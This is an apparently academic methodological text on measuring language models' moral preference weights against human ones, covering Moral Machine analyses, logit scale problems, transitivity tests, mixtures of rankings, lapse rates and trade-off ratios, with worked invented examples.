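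A persona can serve as a kind of respondent, since the same description can accompany every scenario. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) built personas of real chief executives from public information. For 25 executives, they compared four versions of the persona, each built from different inputs. One version contained demographic details and numerical scores for five moral concerns, which software had calculated from the executive's speeches, interviews and reports. When these personas filled in a moral questionnaire, their answers correlated with the supplied scores at 0.60 to 0.67 for four of the concerns, but at only 0.18 for respect for authority. Personas built from demographic details alone, or from the texts alone, showed little consistent agreement with the scores.

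The variation between such respondents thus depends heavily on what the researcher puts in the prompt. A random effect for personas measures how much the weights vary across that set of descriptions, and more extreme descriptions would probably produce a larger spread. It is informative about a human population only if the personas represent that population and answer as its members would. The high correlations for the numerical version are weak evidence of this, because a model that simply followed the numbers in its instructions would also produce them.

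### Individual weights in the Moral Machine

People do have weights of their own, but the Moral Machine collected only thirteen answers per session. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used partial pooling to estimate individual weights from so few answers. They reduced 24 characters and situational features to 18 more abstract ones, such as being old, female or a doctor. Their model is a conditional logit in which the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum over everyone it saves. Each visitor's 18 weights come from a normal distribution for the group,

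w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ),

where Σ contains the variance of each weight and the covariances between them. The covariances let the analysis learn about one feature from another. If people who give infants a high weight also tend to give pregnant women a high weight, a choice that reveals the first is evidence about the second.

To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues fitted it to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish visitors. The prior matters because 18 features have 153 correlations. Their prior on these correlations was the LKJ distribution with parameter 2, which mildly favours weak correlations. With two features, this prior makes a correlation of 0.9 about a fifth as likely as one of zero. They also gave the group's average weights a prior centred on zero, with the same covariance Σ as the individual weights. This is odd because a strong preference that everyone shares would have a small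 variance and an average far from zero, a combination this prior makes unlikely.

They tested the model mainly by predicting people's answers. From 10,000 visitors, they drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The hierarchical model was more accurate than one that gave everyone the same weights, so individual differences were worth modelling. It was also more accurate than estimating each person separately. Its accuracy improved with larger samples because other people's answers help to estimate the group distribution, which separate estimates don't use. In another sample of 1,727 American visitors, people answered faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty, which suggests that they found the choices that were harder to predict more difficult.

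One limitation is that the normal distribution cannot represent a population split into groups with opposite rankings. Another is that the test measured how well the model predicted choices, and a model can predict well even when some of its weights are wrong.

### Context effects among 132 people

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* used a crossed analysis to study how added context changes willingness to break a moral rule. In one scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. One version adds that the killing could prevent further deaths, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages the respondent's family. Nearly all of the 22 language models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

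The human survey had 132 respondents, mostly young Europeans, and 20 scenarios. Each person saw one version of each scenario. The authors fitted a logit with a random intercept for each person and each scenario, and obtained these estimates:

| Version | Change in log-odds of breaking the rule | Standard error | Probability for a typical person and scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | – | 0.61 |
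| Better consequences | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Emotional description | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Close relationship | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.55 between people and 1.25 between scenarios, so answers depended much more on the scenario than on the person. The basic version's log-odds of 0.44 had a standard error of 0.30. Nearly all of that error came from variation between the 20 scenarios, which contributes 1.25/√20, or 0.28, so recruiting another thousand people would hardly have improved the estimate.

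The logit analysis had no random slopes, so its standard errors of 0.13 don't include any variation in the effects between scenarios. A second test used the average shift across scenarios, which does include that variation. For a close relationship, the results imply a test statistic of about 3.4 in the second test, compared with 5.1 in the logit. For better consequences, the statistics are 3.5 and 3.4. This suggests that the effect of a close relationship differs between scenarios, while the effect of better consequences is more uniform. All three effects are clear in both analyses.

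The order of the effects is less certain. The paper emphasises that people responded most to relationships, while most models responded most to consequences. Among people, those two effects differ by 0.24, with a standard error of probably about 0.13, so chance could explain the human ranking even before accounting for the uncertainty added by the choice of scenarios.

### Takemoto's comparison of 75 configurations

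In a second-stage analysis, the researcher first estimates weights for each language model and then analyses those estimates as data. In the 2026 study, Takemoto estimated the nine Moral Machine effects for each of 75 configurations and calculated their distance from the human effects, which is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. The distance was roughly proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.10, so models ten times larger were about 21 per cent closer to people. Size explained half the variation in the logarithm of the distance.

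Related models may resemble one another, so Takemoto also fitted a mixed model to the logarithm of the distance, with a random intercept and a random slope for size in each model family. The coefficients were −0.120 for size, −0.156 for reasoning at length and 0.057 for their interaction (p = 0.024). With size in billions of parameters, these coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 per cent at 1 billion, 20 per cent at 10 billion and 9 per cent at 100 billion. The predicted benefit disappears at around 500 billion. Release date made no detectable difference, although 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 and 2025.

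The adjustment for families is weaker than it looks. There were only five families, and one was "Other". The estimated correlation between the random intercepts and slopes was −1.00, a common sign that there is too little data to estimate both. Some configurations were the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and a family effect does not account for their closer resemblance. A random effect for each underlying model would account for it and allow a more direct comparison of the two modes.

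A language model that answered at random would have zero for all nine effects and a distance slightly above 1, which is about what Takemoto's simplest mixed model predicts for one with 10 billion parameters. Some of the improvement with size could therefore come from larger models answering more consistently.

The second stage treated each distance as exact, although it was calculated from estimated effects. Random error in those effects makes the distance too large on average, because the expected squared distance is the true squared distance plus the sum of the nine error variances. For the reasoning models, that sum is about 0.008 if the generator divided their 5,000 scenarios equally among the six character factors. This would raise a true distance of 0.71 by less than 1 per cent, so sampling error hardly affects the conclusions.

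Wording could matter more, since all the models received the same prompt. If each effect typically changed by 0.1 under another reasonable wording, the sum would be 0.09, and a distance of 0.71 would appear as about 0.77. If small models are more sensitive to wording, this inflation would exaggerate the benefit of size.

Researchers can account for first-stage error by repeating the whole analysis many times, each time resampling the scenarios and wordings, re-estimating the effects, recalculating the distances and refitting the second-stage model. The spread of the resulting coefficients reflects error from both stages, but the average distance is still too large unless the researcher also subtracts the estimated error variances from its square. A single hierarchical model of all the answers avoids the separate stages but requires much more computation.

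## Checking that one set of weights describes the answers

A regression returns a weight for every factor even if the respondent weighs nothing consistently. Suppose a model saves the larger group in half its conversations, regardless of age, and the younger group in the other half, regardless of number. In a balanced design, number and age both have an average effect of 0.50. The model uses only one factor in each conversation, but these averages make it look as if it compromises between the two. Before interpreting the weights, researchers therefore need to check them against the answers.

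### Predicting held-out scenarios

The researcher fits the weights to some scenarios and uses them to predict the answers to others. All answers to one scenario have to go on the same side of the split, or the regression will be tested on scenarios it was fitted to. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) follows this rule in a study of games about shared resources.

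The share of correct predictions is a weak test by itself. For the model in the running example, three ways of predicting an answer give these results:

| Prediction based on | Correct predictions | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.69 |
| Number only | 91% | 0.30 |
| Number, age and law | 91% | 0.25 |

Adding age and law does not change which group the model is predicted to save, so the share of correct predictions stays the same. But the log loss improves. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of the answer the model gave, so lower values are better.

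The 91 per cent standard does not apply to every set of answers. People are more divided in this example, so even someone who knew the exact probabilities could predict only 71 per cent of their answers. With real data, the researcher can estimate this ceiling by using half the answers to each scenario to predict the other half.

Published fits are often good. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility to each outcome in four domains, such as countries and policies. For seven models, these utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices. One ranking therefore accounts for most of the choices, but readers can learn little about the smaller weights from such a figure without a simple baseline for comparison.

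### Interactions and priority rules

A weighted sum of the factors can predict a respondent's answers well even if the respondent does not add up the factors. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better. They first described each person by a single act and gave every act an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. They then rated 160 people described by two acts each. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73 per cent of the variation in these people's ratings.

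To test the rule, they compared groups of people whose ratings had nearly equal sums. In every model, people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong ranked above people with two minor virtues. The average gap was 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. This gap is small, but there would be almost none if the models simply added the ratings. They also ran their procedure on a simulated judge who always added the ratings, to measure how much distortion the procedure produced. A study of factor weights could do the same by simulating answers from the fitted weights, running the whole analysis on them and comparing the results with those from the real answers.

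In a factorial design, the direct test is to add products of factors to the logit and see whether the log loss on held-out scenarios falls. The logit needs no such products in the running example, because age has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other factors are, even though its effect on the model's probabilities varies with them.

A priority rule is an extreme kind of interaction. A respondent might save the larger group, consider age only if the groups are equal in size, and consider the law only if the ages are equal too. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) calls this a lexicographic model, because the respondent compares options one feature at a time, just as we compare words letter by letter to put them in alphabetical order.

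When every factor has two levels, a weighted sum can reproduce a priority rule exactly. For example, weights of 4 for number, 2 for age and 1 for law give the same choices as a rule that compares number first, then age, then law, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it. Some evidence for priority rules is therefore ambiguous. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that one attribute often dominated a model's choice of patient, much as in a lexicographic order, and that the DeepSeek models put age first. The patients combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health, so sufficiently unequal weights could have produced the same ranking.

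Probabilities help to distinguish a number-first rule from a weighted sum. The running example's model favours the larger group in every case, as a number-first rule would, but the larger group's share falls from 0.99 to 0.77 when age and law both favour the smaller group. A strict number-first rule with occasional random errors would give the same share in all four rows. If the model always gives the same answer, the researcher can vary the difference in group size, for example by comparing five people with five, four and one. Under a number-first rule, age matters only when the groups are the same size, whereas under a weighted sum its influence on the choice fades gradually as the difference grows.

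If the rule fits better, the study should report the order of priorities and how often the answers follow it. A trade-off ratio would be misleading, because under the rule no difference in age could make up for one extra death. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that researchers can build such a rule into the step that turns values into answers, but that this choice is not neutral, because it treats the refusal to trade as a habit of answering rather than part of the person's fundamental commitments.

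### Swapping the options

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model expresses indifference by always picking A when the prompt gives it no other way to do so. Averaging the two orders counts such answers as a 50–50 choice, which greatly improved predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models.

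If this explanation is right, position should change the more likely answer only in close choices, which a moral study can check. Suppose the logit has a position constant of 0.5. Swapping the groups should then change the more likely answer only when the weighted sum is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the answer also changes outside that range, the weights do not describe how the model chooses, and averaging the two orders would hide the problem.

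### Three tests of transitivity

If every option has a fixed utility, preferences are transitive. A respondent who judges X worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, must also judge X worse than Z. No single set of weights can describe answers that break this rule, but a respondent can give transitive answers without weighing anything.

Answers vary, so there are several ways to turn this into a test. Wasson, Song and colleagues, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used three:

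- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the respondent follows at least half the time in every pair.
- The high certainty model requires the respondent to follow it at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings, from which the respondent draws a new one for each answer.

For example, let X be cruelty to an animal, Y cheating on an exam and Z mocking one's own team. Each row of this invented table gives the probabilities that a model judges the first act in each pair to be worse.

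| X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Single ranking | At the 0.9 level | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the third row, X beats Y and Y beats Z 90 per cent of the time. If each answer came from a complete ranking, at least 80 per cent of the rankings would have both X above Y and Y above Z, so X would beat Z at least 80 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 60 per cent, so no mixture fits. In the fourth row, the preferences form a circle, but a model that used the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY equally often would produce exactly these probabilities. With three options, a mixture fits whenever

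0 ≤ P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

A conditional logit with fixed weights is stricter than the weak test because its log-odds must add across comparisons. If X beats Y and Y beats Z with probability 0.70 each, X must beat Z with probability 0.84.

### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues applied these tests to five models between January and April 2026. They used one-sentence stories, each about a violation of one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one story, a woman throws her cat across the room, and in another, a marathon runner takes a shortcut. For each pair of stories, the model chose which was morally worse.

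Seven principles make 21 pairs, so six blocks of stories, from more to less severe, made 126. Each model saw every pair in both orders. This gave 60 choice sets, one for each model, block and order. Each set contained 21 probabilities, which the researchers read from the first token. The mixture test needs further conditions when there are seven options, so they used a linear program to check whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce each set.

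| Model | Single ranking | At the 0.9 level | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| **All models** | **36 of 60** | **8** | **13** |

Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In the fourth block, Gemini ranked harm to physical care as the worst violation in one order and the least bad in the other. Differences in ranking between blocks are easier to defend, because the blocks use different stories.

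The answers are closer to a single ranking than the 60 per cent pass rate may suggest. If the more likely answer in each pair were random, only 0.24 per cent of sets would form a ranking. A set also fails the test if even one of its 35 triples is circular, and the detailed results show that 15 of the 24 failing sets had exactly one. Across all 60 sets, 39 of 2,100 triples were circular, or about 2 per cent.

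But passing may not reflect moral judgement. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same order, a model that always picked the first story would produce a perfect ranking, which would reverse after the swap. Gemini's near-reversal could be a partial case of this. A ranking that stays the same after the swap is therefore much better evidence of moral judgement than one found using only one order.

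Wasson and colleagues note several limits. All five models answered without reasoning, and reasoning might make their choices more or less consistent. The study used people's ratings to decide which principle each story represented and how severe the violation was, but did not check whether the models agreed. Within a block, severity could differ by about one point on a five-point scale, and violations of physical care were always rated more severe than violations of loyalty, so the rankings may partly reflect severity. These differences do not affect the transitivity tests, which would apply to any seven stories.

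### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test, although none of its individual sets had.

The paper states that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Its detailed results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the ranking in its fourth block, in both orders.

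A small invented example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that was never there:

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Single ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Set 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fits | Fits |

If several sets of answers each fit a mixture, their average does too, so this test becomes easier to pass as researchers pool more data. A study that pools wordings, orders and templates before fitting a logit has the same problem, because its weights may describe the average accurately without describing any single condition. Researchers should run the checks within each condition first, then report how much the weights vary across conditions, for example with random slopes.

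### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about coherence. They modelled the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer with scale, falling below 1 per cent of triples in the largest models. Random preferences would be circular in 25 per cent of triples.

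The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the moral stories, about 2 per cent of triples were circular, and only 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. One study reports the share of triples that fail, while the other counts a whole set as failing if it contains a single circular triple. *Utility Engineering* also averaged the two orders first, which can remove circular triples. Many of its comparisons were probably also easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike. The increase with scale is good evidence that larger models have more orderly preferences over very different outcomes, but weaker evidence that they have stable weights for closely matched moral considerations.

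Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate depends on the shape of the curve as well as on a stable ranking, so a researcher should check separately that the rate holds for each option order and question wording.

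Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested consistency without assuming any formula for utility. Each of 39 models answered five ethical questions together in 161 rounds, choosing each time from a different set of 100 combinations of answers. Seror scored how consistent each model's choices were with one another and compared the scores with those of random choices. Only seven of the 39 models beat 95 per cent of the random scores, though this was more than the roughly two expected by chance. Seror also estimated weights for the five questions, but warns that their validity is limited because no model was fully consistent.

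### Several rankings in one model

A model may give inconsistent answers because it switches between internally consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this with seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In their Moral Machine task, a model chose which of two people to sacrifice. Each pair came from a list of 50 people who differed in features such as age, profession and whether they were crossing legally.

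Chawla and colleagues first tested a stricter form of transitivity. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Every model broke this rule more than chance allows, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. They conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the choices. That conclusion holds if the noise is equally large for every option, but a single ranking with unequal noise, as in *Utility Engineering*, can break the stricter rule.

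They then fitted a mixture in which the probability of choosing i over j is

Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk))) ].

Here π_k is the share of answers that come from ranking k, θ_ik is the score of person i in that ranking, and α_k is the probability of choosing at random. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and its gains on Moral Machine choices were among the largest.

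The effective number of rankings on the Moral Machine task ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is best read as "several", because it is close to the fit's maximum of five and the method recovered five rankings less reliably from simulated data. Gemma also broke the stricter rule despite needing only one ranking, so something other than a mixture must explain its violations. Needing several rankings does not always mean that a model has several sets of values, because four models also needed more than one when asked which isotope had the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer.

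Several rankings were also needed to describe people's choices. About 59 per cent of their comparisons came from a ranking that favoured children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent from one that favoured doctors and executives over them. A single set of human weights would hide this minority, even though Kim, Kwon and colleagues found that preferences ran in the same direction in every demographic subgroup of Moral Machine visitors.

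For factor weights, the equivalent is a logit with several sets of weights and a share for each set. If it predicts answers to held-out scenarios clearly better than a logit with one set, the study should report every set with its share.

### Lapses

A model may also ignore the scenario in some of its answers. If it does so with probability ε and then picks either group at random, the probability of saving A becomes

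P(A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−βV)) + ε/2,

where V is the weighted sum and β is the precision, which measures how closely the other answers follow it.

Even a few lapses can look like an interaction between factors. Suppose the model in the running example lapses in 10 per cent of its answers and has an age weight of 0.6 in the rest. An analysis that ignores the lapses would find an age weight of about 0.14 when number and law favour the same group, and 0.45 when they conflict. The lapses hold down the highest probabilities, so age seems to matter less in easy cases, and the researcher might mistake this for a priority rule. Some very one-sided scenarios, such as five people against one pet, help to estimate the lapse rate ε, because nearly all the unexpected answers there are lapses.

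Abels and colleagues estimated preferences, precision and lapses together, along with limits on planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves. The three language models they studied played games in which they could keep money, benefit a partner or protect the environment. The joint statistical model predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than one that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions. The researchers fixed the scale by making the sizes of the main weights add up to 1.

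The weights did not carry over well from simple questions to the games. When the models chose between stated payoffs, they valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they gave the partner's money almost no weight. Because weights that describe one task well can describe another poorly, researchers who report a single set should name the task.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from how the model makes decisions. A factor may have little effect because its weight is low or because the lapse rate is high. In a moral study, the researcher can repeat the fit with the lapse rate fixed at 0, 5 and 10 per cent, and report which weights change.

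## Separating different priorities from more decisive answers

In the running example, age has the same utility weight for people and the model. Yet age changes the model's choices only about a third as often as it changes people's, and it counts for a third as much relative to number. These comparisons all use the same answers, but they disagree because respondents can differ both in their priorities and in how consistently they follow them.

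### Why raw utility weights are not comparable

A logit estimates the underlying weight a respondent gives a factor divided by the spread of the noise in the respondent's choices, and each dataset has its own noise. If the model's choices are as noisy as people's, its estimated weights of 3.0, 0.6 and 1.2 mean that it gives number and the law three times as much weight as people do. If its choices have a third of the noise, its underlying weights are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4, which means that it gives number and the law the same weight as people do, and age much less. Both interpretations predict the same answers in every scenario.

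Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, raised this problem in marketing research, where many papers compared logit coefficients from different sources. They pointed out that the coefficients will differ in size if the amount of noise differs, even when the true weights are identical. Allison (1999) gave sociologists the same warning in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. In his data on the promotion of biochemists, reproduced in a handout of the same title by Williams, the coefficient for duration is 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women. Duration might matter less for women, or women's promotions might depend more on things the regression left out. Allison notes that putting both groups into one regression and testing whether the coefficients differ does not help, because the test has the same flaw. A researcher who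 pools human and model answers and adds an interaction between "respondent is a model" and age will have the same problem.

Part of the noise comes from the researcher's choice of factors. Mood (2010) emphasises in *Logistic Regression* that leaving a variable out of a logit changes the other coefficients, even if that variable is unrelated to the others. In the running example, age is unrelated to number and the law because the design is balanced. If age were the only factor in the analysis, its weight would still fall from 0.6 to 0.47 for people and to 0.17 for the model, because the effects of number and the law would count as noise, and they are larger for the model. The two regressions therefore need the same factors. Even then, people may react to details that no factor covers, such as how a character looks in a picture.

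Buis (2015) replied to Mood in *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. Comparing raw weights is reasonable when the question is about the odds themselves, such as how much a change in age would move a bookmaker's odds on each respondent's next answer. The comparison is misleading when a researcher treats the weights as measures of how much each respondent cares about age.

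### Three verdicts on the same answers

In each cell of this table, the first figure is for people and the second for the model.

| Comparison | Number | Age | Law | Looks equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.42 and 0.83 | 0.23 and 0.08 | 0.15 and 0.14 | Law |
| Utility weight | 1.0 and 3.0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.2 | Age |
| Utility weight relative to number | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | Law |

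Average effects measure how often a factor changes the outcome in a given mix of scenarios. A regulator needs them to work out how many more young people than old people a system would save. By this measure, age affects the model's choices much less than people's, while the law affects both about equally.

Utility weights measure how much a factor shifts the log-odds, given the respondent's usual noise. They are the right weights for predicting how the same respondent will answer new scenarios. The model's utility weight for age is the same as people's.

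Relative weights describe priorities by measuring how much of one factor would make up for another. Relative to number, the model here gives age a third of the weight that people do. Number is the unit, so its weight is equal for the model and for people by construction, and this comparison cannot show whether the model cares more about number than people do.

In this example, the law is equal and age is not, whether measured by average effects or relative weights, but that is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

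### A model with the same priorities and larger weights

Another invented model, the amplified model, has utility weights exactly three times people's, at 3.0 for number, 1.8 for age and 1.2 for the law. Its priorities are identical to people's, since age still counts 0.6 times as much as number and the law 0.4 times. Its average effects are 0.69, 0.28 and 0.22, compared with 0.42, 0.23 and 0.15 for people. The distance between the two sets, calculated as in Takemoto's 2026 study, is 0.29. A model that answered at random would be 0.50 away from people, so the amplified model would seem to be less than halfway from random answers to human judgement.

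Dividing the average effects by the effect of number does not solve the problem. The ratio of age's effect to number's would be 0.55 for people and 0.40 for the amplified model, even though their priorities are the same.

Greater decisiveness can even make an average effect smaller. Suppose people's weight for number rose from 1.0 to 1.1, slightly more than their weights for age and the law combined. The average effect of age would then be 0.22 for people. A model with the same priorities but no noise would always save the larger group, so its average effect of age would be zero.

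Differences in decisiveness affect how to interpret the largest published comparison. Ahmad and Takemoto treat an effect that exceeds people's by more than about 0.3, in the same direction, as a sign that the model may be overemphasising a moral principle. In the running example, a model with all its weights five times the human ones would exceed people's effect of number by 0.32, even though it gives each factor the same relative importance as people do. Some of their findings need another explanation, such as Claude 3 Opus favouring less fit people when humans favour fitter ones, because a change in decisiveness cannot reverse the sign of a weight.

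For a model that answers with one token, changing the temperature tests this directly, because temperature sets the scale of the noise. At temperature 3, the amplified model would answer exactly as people do. The original model in the running example would have average effects of 0.44, 0.08 and 0.16. Its effects for number and the law would be close to people's, but most of the gap in age would remain.

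### Comparing ratios across datasets

The simplest remedy is to compare trade-off ratios with the same reference factor in the denominator. Helveston notes that these ratios do not depend on the size of the noise.

The reference factor must influence everyone in the comparison in the same direction. Number does not meet this condition for every model, though it seems a natural choice. Ahmad and Takemoto report average effects of about −0.3 for number in both PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, which means these models tended to save the smaller group. Dividing by a negative weight would reverse the signs of the other factors' weights, so a preference for the young would appear as a preference for the old. A weight near zero would make the ratios unstable, as happened with the price of hotel rooms.

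The same difficulty arises when weights vary between people. If the weights of age and number both follow normal distributions, some people will have a weight for number near zero, and the ratio of the age weight to the number weight will have infinite variance across the population. In an example about yogurt choices, Helveston shows that letting the price weight follow a normal distribution increased the variance of the estimated ratio about a hundredfold. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying a distribution for the ratio itself and estimating it directly.

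Another option is to express each weight as a share of the total, which avoids relying on a single factor. *Comparing patients’ and other stakeholders’ preferences for outcomes of integrated care* does this with preferences about health care in eight European countries. In the running example, the shares for number, age and law are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for people and 0.63, 0.13 and 0.25 for the model. These shares come from the same answers as the ratios, but now all three factors differ, including law, whose weight relative to number was equal. This happens because the shares must add up to 1, so a lower share for age raises the other two. Shares are most useful for checking whether priorities match overall, and ratios for identifying which trade-off differs.

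### A pooled logit with a free relative scale

Ratios describe the difference in priorities, but a researcher may also want to test whether one set of priorities could have produced both datasets. Swait and Louviere's test does this with ordinary logit software. It assumes that people's log-odds of saving A are Σ β_k x_k and the model's are

μ Σ β_k x_k,

with the same weights β in both. The relative scale μ measures how much more decisive the model is.

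Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs*, set out the procedure, which for a conditional logit with K weights works as follows:

1. Fit a separate logit to each dataset and add the two log-likelihoods to get L₁.
2. Multiply all the feature differences in the model's dataset by a trial value of μ, combine the two datasets and fit one logit. Repeat this for many values of μ and keep the highest log-likelihood, L₂.
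3. Calculate −2(L₂ − L₁). If the priorities are equal, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. If the test does not reject equal priorities, fit the combined data again with μ fixed at 1 to get L₃. The statistic −2(L₃ − L₂), with one degree of freedom, tests whether the scales are equal too.

Suppose people and a model each give 1,000 independent answers, spread evenly over the eight cases of the running example and in exactly the expected proportions. For the amplified model, the statistic for equal priorities is 0, and the statistic for equal scales is over 130, above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. These results correctly indicate that the model has the same priorities as people but differs in decisiveness. For the original model, the best common weights are about 1.03, 0.31 and 0.38, with a relative scale of 2.9. The statistic for equal priorities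 is about 23, above the threshold of 5.99, so the test rejects equal priorities.

If equal preferences are rejected, the test for equal scales no longer has a clear meaning. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports this outcome in a comparison of South Africa and Zimbabwe. With a test statistic of 44.47, the researchers rejected equal preferences between the countries. They could not test for a difference in scale, and they analysed each country separately.

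We can continue by assuming that one factor has the same weight in both datasets and letting the others differ. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scotland and Sweden, explains that letting the scale differ between datasets requires such a restriction. The researchers held the weight of the research's purpose equal across the two countries because it had not differed significantly between them in a pooled logit that ignored scale.

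That rule can determine the conclusion in advance. In the running example, it would select age, whose raw weights are equal, so the relative scale would be 1 and the researcher would conclude that the model overweights number and the law. If the researcher held number equal instead, the relative scale would be 3, and the conclusion would be that the model underweights age. Both versions fit the answers perfectly, so no statistical test can distinguish them. The researcher should either have a reason from outside the data to treat a factor as equally important to both respondents or report the results with several factors held equal in turn.

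Allowing for a single overall difference in scale may also be too simple. Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, compared 500 interviews about social care with 1,001 online responses to the same questions. About 40 per cent of the online respondents had a degree, compared with 20 per cent of those interviewed. When the analysis allowed for one difference in scale between the surveys, 15 of 30 coefficients still differed significantly. After the researchers also let the scale depend on education and on how quickly people answered, and adjusted for differences in who took part, only five still differed. A gap between a language model and one human sample may therefore reflect who was in the sample as much as it reflects the language model.

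### Reporting priorities and decisiveness separately

A study can avoid much of this trouble by reporting priorities and decisiveness separately for each respondent. It can report priorities as the shares or ratios, and decisiveness as, for example, the sum of the absolute weights. In the running example, that sum is the log-odds of saving A when every factor favours A.

| | People | Original model | Amplified model |
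|---|---|---|---|
| Share of number | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Share of age | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Share of law | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Decisiveness | 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The amplified model differs from people only in the last row, while the original model differs in every row. In Buchanan and Foster's study of investment choices, the trade-off between return and risk was more stable than the strength of the preferences. If the same is true of moral choices, findings about priorities will hold more often than findings about decisiveness when the prompt changes.

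### Inattention and error in human answers

Human average effects are often smaller than a model's partly because people do not always answer in line with their own preferences. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues measured this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026) by repeating eight published conjoint studies on political topics with new respondents. Each person made five choices and then saw the first one again with the left and right options swapped. On average, people chose the same option 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

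Their correction assumes that each person has a definite preference in every pair and reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

repeat agreement = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

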